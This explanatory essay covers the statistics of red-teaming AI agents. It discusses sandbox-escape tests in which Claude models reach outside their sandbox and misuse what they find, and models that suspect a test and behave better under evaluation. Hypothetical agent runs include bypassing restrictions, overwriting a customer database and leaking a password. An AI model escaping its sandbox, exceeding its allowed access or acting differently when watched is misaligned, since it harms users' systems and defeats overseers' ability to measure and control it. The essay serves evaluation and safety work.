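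Two Anthropic tests of sandbox escape show how much a model's measured escape rate depends on the prompts and on what counts as an escape. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model routine tasks in a sandbox with deliberate weaknesses and places something useful just outside it. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, reached outside in 21–32% of more than 1,700 Siren scenarios. In 0.6–1.6% of scenarios, they also used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. In a separate escape test with more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 used outside material in 3.1%. An escape rate of about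 1%, 3% or over 20% could therefore be correct for the same model, depending on the test and the definition.

Small edits to the instructions changed the Siren rates a lot. In five of six models, the rate of reaching outside fell by 23 to 26 percentage points when the researchers removed text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly. Removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed the rate by at most 6 points. In these scenarios, a sentence about authority or thoroughness mattered more than a deadline, even though a deadline is the obvious thing to blame in an example like the copying agent's.

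A fair comparison of two models therefore uses the same prompts, number of attempts, sampling settings, tools and judge for both. Even then, the comparison ranks the models only on those prompts, and the difference may be due to chance.

### Which differences could be chance

Faisal reports the following results for Anthropic's escape test. The counts and intervals assume exactly 1,800 scenarios, each run once and independent of the others.

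| Model | Used outside material | Scenarios | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 56 | 2.4–4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 59 | 2.5–4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 92 | 4.1–6.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 702 | 37–41% |

The difference of 0.2 percentage points between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so it's no reason to call either model safer. Comparing the models scenario by scenario wouldn't change that. Even if Opus 5.5 had used outside material in every scenario where Mythos 5.2 did, they would differ in only three scenarios, and all three differences would be in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

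The 36-point difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 is about 29 standard errors, so chance can't explain it. Sonnet 5.5's rate lies in between, 2 points above that of Mythos 5.2. That gap is about three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance if the scenarios were independent.

They may not be. Siren's scenarios, for example, all come from 26 environments, or about 65 scenarios per environment. A model that notices a weakness in one scenario will probably notice it in others with the same environment. If the results within an environment have a correlation of only 0.05, the variance of the overall rate is multiplied by:

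1 + (65 − 1) × 0.05 = 4.2

The 1,700 scenarios would then provide only as much information as about 400 independent ones. If the escape test has a similar structure, its intervals should be about twice as wide. Chance could then explain the gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 would still be far too large for chance to explain.

Some developers already note when a difference in results may be noise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on pre-release tests, describes the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's but within the margin of error.

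Siren is also a better way to test fixes than retrying one prompt. The researchers described the sandbox and its rules in the instructions, gave the model a tool for reporting weaknesses, and added auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. With all three, the models reached outside the sandbox in 0–3.7% of scenarios, and five of the six never misused what they found. Finding no misuse in 1,700 scenarios is still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.18%, or more if the scenarios aren't independent. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also used Siren to tune auto mode, so its results on Siren probably overstate how well it works, unless they held out some scenarios for the final test.

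### Dividing a budget between prompts and repeats

A red team with a fixed number of runs has to choose between trying more prompts and repeating the ones it has. One run per prompt gives the most precise estimate of the average bypass rate. Suppose 10% of prompts have a bypass rate of 0.20 and the other 90% have a rate of 0.01, so the average is 0.029. The variance of the rate between prompts, B, is then about 0.0032, and the average variance within a prompt, W, is about 0.025. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is 0.53 percentage points for one run on each of 1,000 prompts, 0.76 points for ten runs on each of 100, and 1.87 points for 100 runs on each of ten.

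New prompts aren't always free, however. For an agent, somebody has to build the files, accounts and tools of each scenario and check that they work. The best number of repeats is then:

m = √[(cost of a new scenario / cost of a run) × (W / B)]

If a new scenario costs $5 and each run costs $0.50, this gives about nine runs per scenario. The table shows what a budget of $1,000 buys.

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Total runs | Standard error of the average rate |
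|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | 181 | 1.25 points |
| 9 | 105 | 945 | 0.76 points |
| 100 | 18 | 1,800 | 1.39 points |

The last plan has nearly twice as many runs as the middle one but is much less precise, because 18 scenarios are too few to represent the rest.

The team doesn't know B and W in advance, but can estimate them from a small trial with two runs per scenario. W is half the share of scenarios in which the two runs end differently, and that share would be about 5% in this example. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's main behavioural audit ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, or two per scenario. This design covers many situations and can still separate variation between scenarios from variation within them.

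A search for the worst case should depart from this plan, because its aim is to find and measure the most dangerous scenarios, not to estimate an average. The team can choose scenarios it expects to be dangerous and use early results to decide how to allocate the remaining runs.

Suppose the team has 100 scenarios with the same mixture of rates and can do 1,000 runs in total. It first runs each scenario five times and keeps those with at least one bypass. On average this keeps about seven of the ten dangerous scenarios and four of the 90 others. The team then splits the remaining 500 runs among the scenarios it kept, which gives each about 45 more. In 45 runs, a dangerous scenario will produce about nine bypasses and any other scenario will usually produce at most one, so the team can easily tell them apart. If the team instead divided all 1,000 runs evenly, each scenario would get ten, and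 many scenarios of both kinds would show exactly one bypass.

This plan misses about three of the ten dangerous scenarios, so a team that can't accept that should use more runs in the first stage. Any team using the plan has to estimate each scenario's failure rate from the second stage alone, because it kept only scenarios that failed in the first. A team that also wants the failure rate in ordinary use should reserve part of the budget for a random set of scenarios, because the average over the scenarios it kept doesn't measure that rate.

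### When the model suspects a test

None of these calculations helps if the model behaves differently in use than in testing. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In 96% of cases in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

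Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent bypasses restrictions in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 90% of test runs and 10% of real ones:

rate in tests = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%
rate in use = 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%

Drawing more samples in the test would only measure the 1.4% more precisely.

A tester might try to recover the 5% by looking only at the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion. If the model voiced suspicion in 96% of runs, as the institute found, only about 20 runs out of 500 would remain. Those runs may also be unusual, because scenarios with an obvious temptation probably arouse more suspicion. The remaining runs would then tend to come from scenarios where the model had less to gain from misbehaving. The model may also suspect a test without saying so.

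A better approach is to make the scenario more realistic, or to add and remove signs of a test while keeping the task the same, and then compare the rates. The tester can't know in advance which way the rate will move, since Hsu and Arnesen's six models behaved less safely in tests than in production. So a model's voiced suspicion is a reason to check the test against real use rather than assume that the real rate is higher.

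### Showing many answers at once

When a red team summarises 1,000 completions, readers need a separate rate for each category of harm, because a single overall rate can hide changes that go in opposite directions. Anthropic found that, in long conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. An average over these categories would also depend on how many conversations of each kind the test happened to include.

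Within a category, the team can group completions that take the same course and report how common each group is. It can then show a representative completion from each group, such as the one that is most similar on average to the others, and the most harmful one. For 1,000 runs of the copying agent, the result might look like this:

| Branch | Runs | 95% interval for the rate | Worst completion in the branch |
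|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and asks | 900 | 88–92% | Asks, but includes a password from the log in its message |
| Looks for a permitted route | 90 | 7.3–11% | Takes the files from an old backup |
| Bypasses the restriction and only reads files | 7 | 0.28–1.4% | Reads salary records |
| Bypasses the restriction and changes files | 3 | 0.06–0.87% | Overwrites a customer database |

The worst completions show what the rates leave out. The leaked password is in a branch that looks safe, and a typical example wouldn't reveal it. But the worst of 900 completions will usually be more extreme than the worst of 90 from the same distribution, so the table has to include the number of runs from which each example was chosen.

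Sorting completions into branches requires reading a lot of text. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers about how they do this. Most looked at five to ten outputs to get an impression of a prompt, often as raw text. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to enter prompts by hand hundreds of times, looking for rare behaviour. Another found many outputs so expensive to generate and so hard to read that they set the temperature to zero. The researchers cared about rare outputs because they matter for reliability and safety, but they had no shared idea of how to measure variation in text. For example, one asked whether stories with different plots are similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

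Reif and colleagues then built GROVE, a program that draws many outputs as paths through one graph. The paths merge where outputs share words and branch where they differ. When they asked a model for short biographies of invented historical figures, the graph showed that most of the figures were called Elara and that most of the biographies followed the same sentence pattern, which no one could have noticed from a single biography.

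Three online studies, with 47, 44 and 40 participants, compared the graph with a plain list of outputs. Participants were faster and more accurate with the graph when judging which of two sets of outputs was more diverse, and they strongly preferred it for that task. They were more accurate with the list when looking for specific differences between two sets or answering questions about a single set. Overall, they favoured having both, with the graph as a summary and the list for details.

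Red teams need to judge both the overall pattern of answers and the details of individual ones. A graph could quickly show that most answers to a request open with a refusal and a few don't. A reader probably needs the full text to tell whether one of those few contains usable instructions. The studies tested neither task, because their outputs were ordinary open-ended writing, not harmful answers.

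A merged graph can also mislead. Suppose that in one run the agent asks for permission, opens the backup and copies a file, and in another it opens the backup without asking and overwrites a file. If the two paths merge at "opens the backup", a reader can trace a route on which the agent asks for permission and then overwrites a file, although no run did this. GROVE keeps the original outputs available, so a reader can check whether any run followed a given route, but no display can show a branch that the samples missed.

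### Cost, secrecy and severe cases

The most obvious objection to repeated sampling is the time and compute it takes. Ten runs in each of 1,800 scenarios make 18,000 runs, and an agent may work for hours on each one. A team can reduce this by stopping early where the result is already clear. If six of the first 20 runs end in a bypass, the rate is very likely above 10%, and a developer who would never accept that rate can start on the repair. The team can then save its repeated runs for behaviour that would be serious even at a low rate. This only partly solves the problem for very long tasks, and a team that can complete only 20 runs and sees no harm in any of them should report that the rate could be as high as 14%.

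Publishing detailed results might also help attackers. They probably already know that repetition helps, since anyone can press a button to get another answer, but a list of prompts with their success rates would show them which ones are worth repeating and roughly how many times. A company can avoid most of this risk by keeping the prompts and harmful completions private and publishing only the success rates by category and within different numbers of attempts, the settings and the judge's criteria. But if the prompts are private, outsiders can't check whether two companies' prompts are comparable. An independent tester could solve that problem by running the same private prompts on both companies' models.

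More seriously, a low rate can hide a severe case. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, all aimed at finishing the user's task. Ten million completions could still include up to 1,000 cases, and the percentage doesn't show how bad the worst of them was. The four security incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had a rate of practically zero, yet each affected somebody's real systems.

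Red-team results are more useful when they include the severity of failures as well as their frequency. Suppose that in 10,000 runs an agent causes 100 minor incidents that cost $10 each and one that costs $1 million. The incident rate is 1.01% and the average cost is about $100 per run. A fix that prevents all the minor incidents but not the severe one would cut the rate by 99% and the average cost by 0.1%.

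The average cost is very uncertain, though, because it depends on one event. A single case in 10,000 runs is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, which puts the average between roughly $3 and $560 per run. More runs would narrow that range slowly and at great expense. The team would probably learn more by working out which conditions made the one severe run possible, then measuring how often the agent causes the same harm under those conditions.
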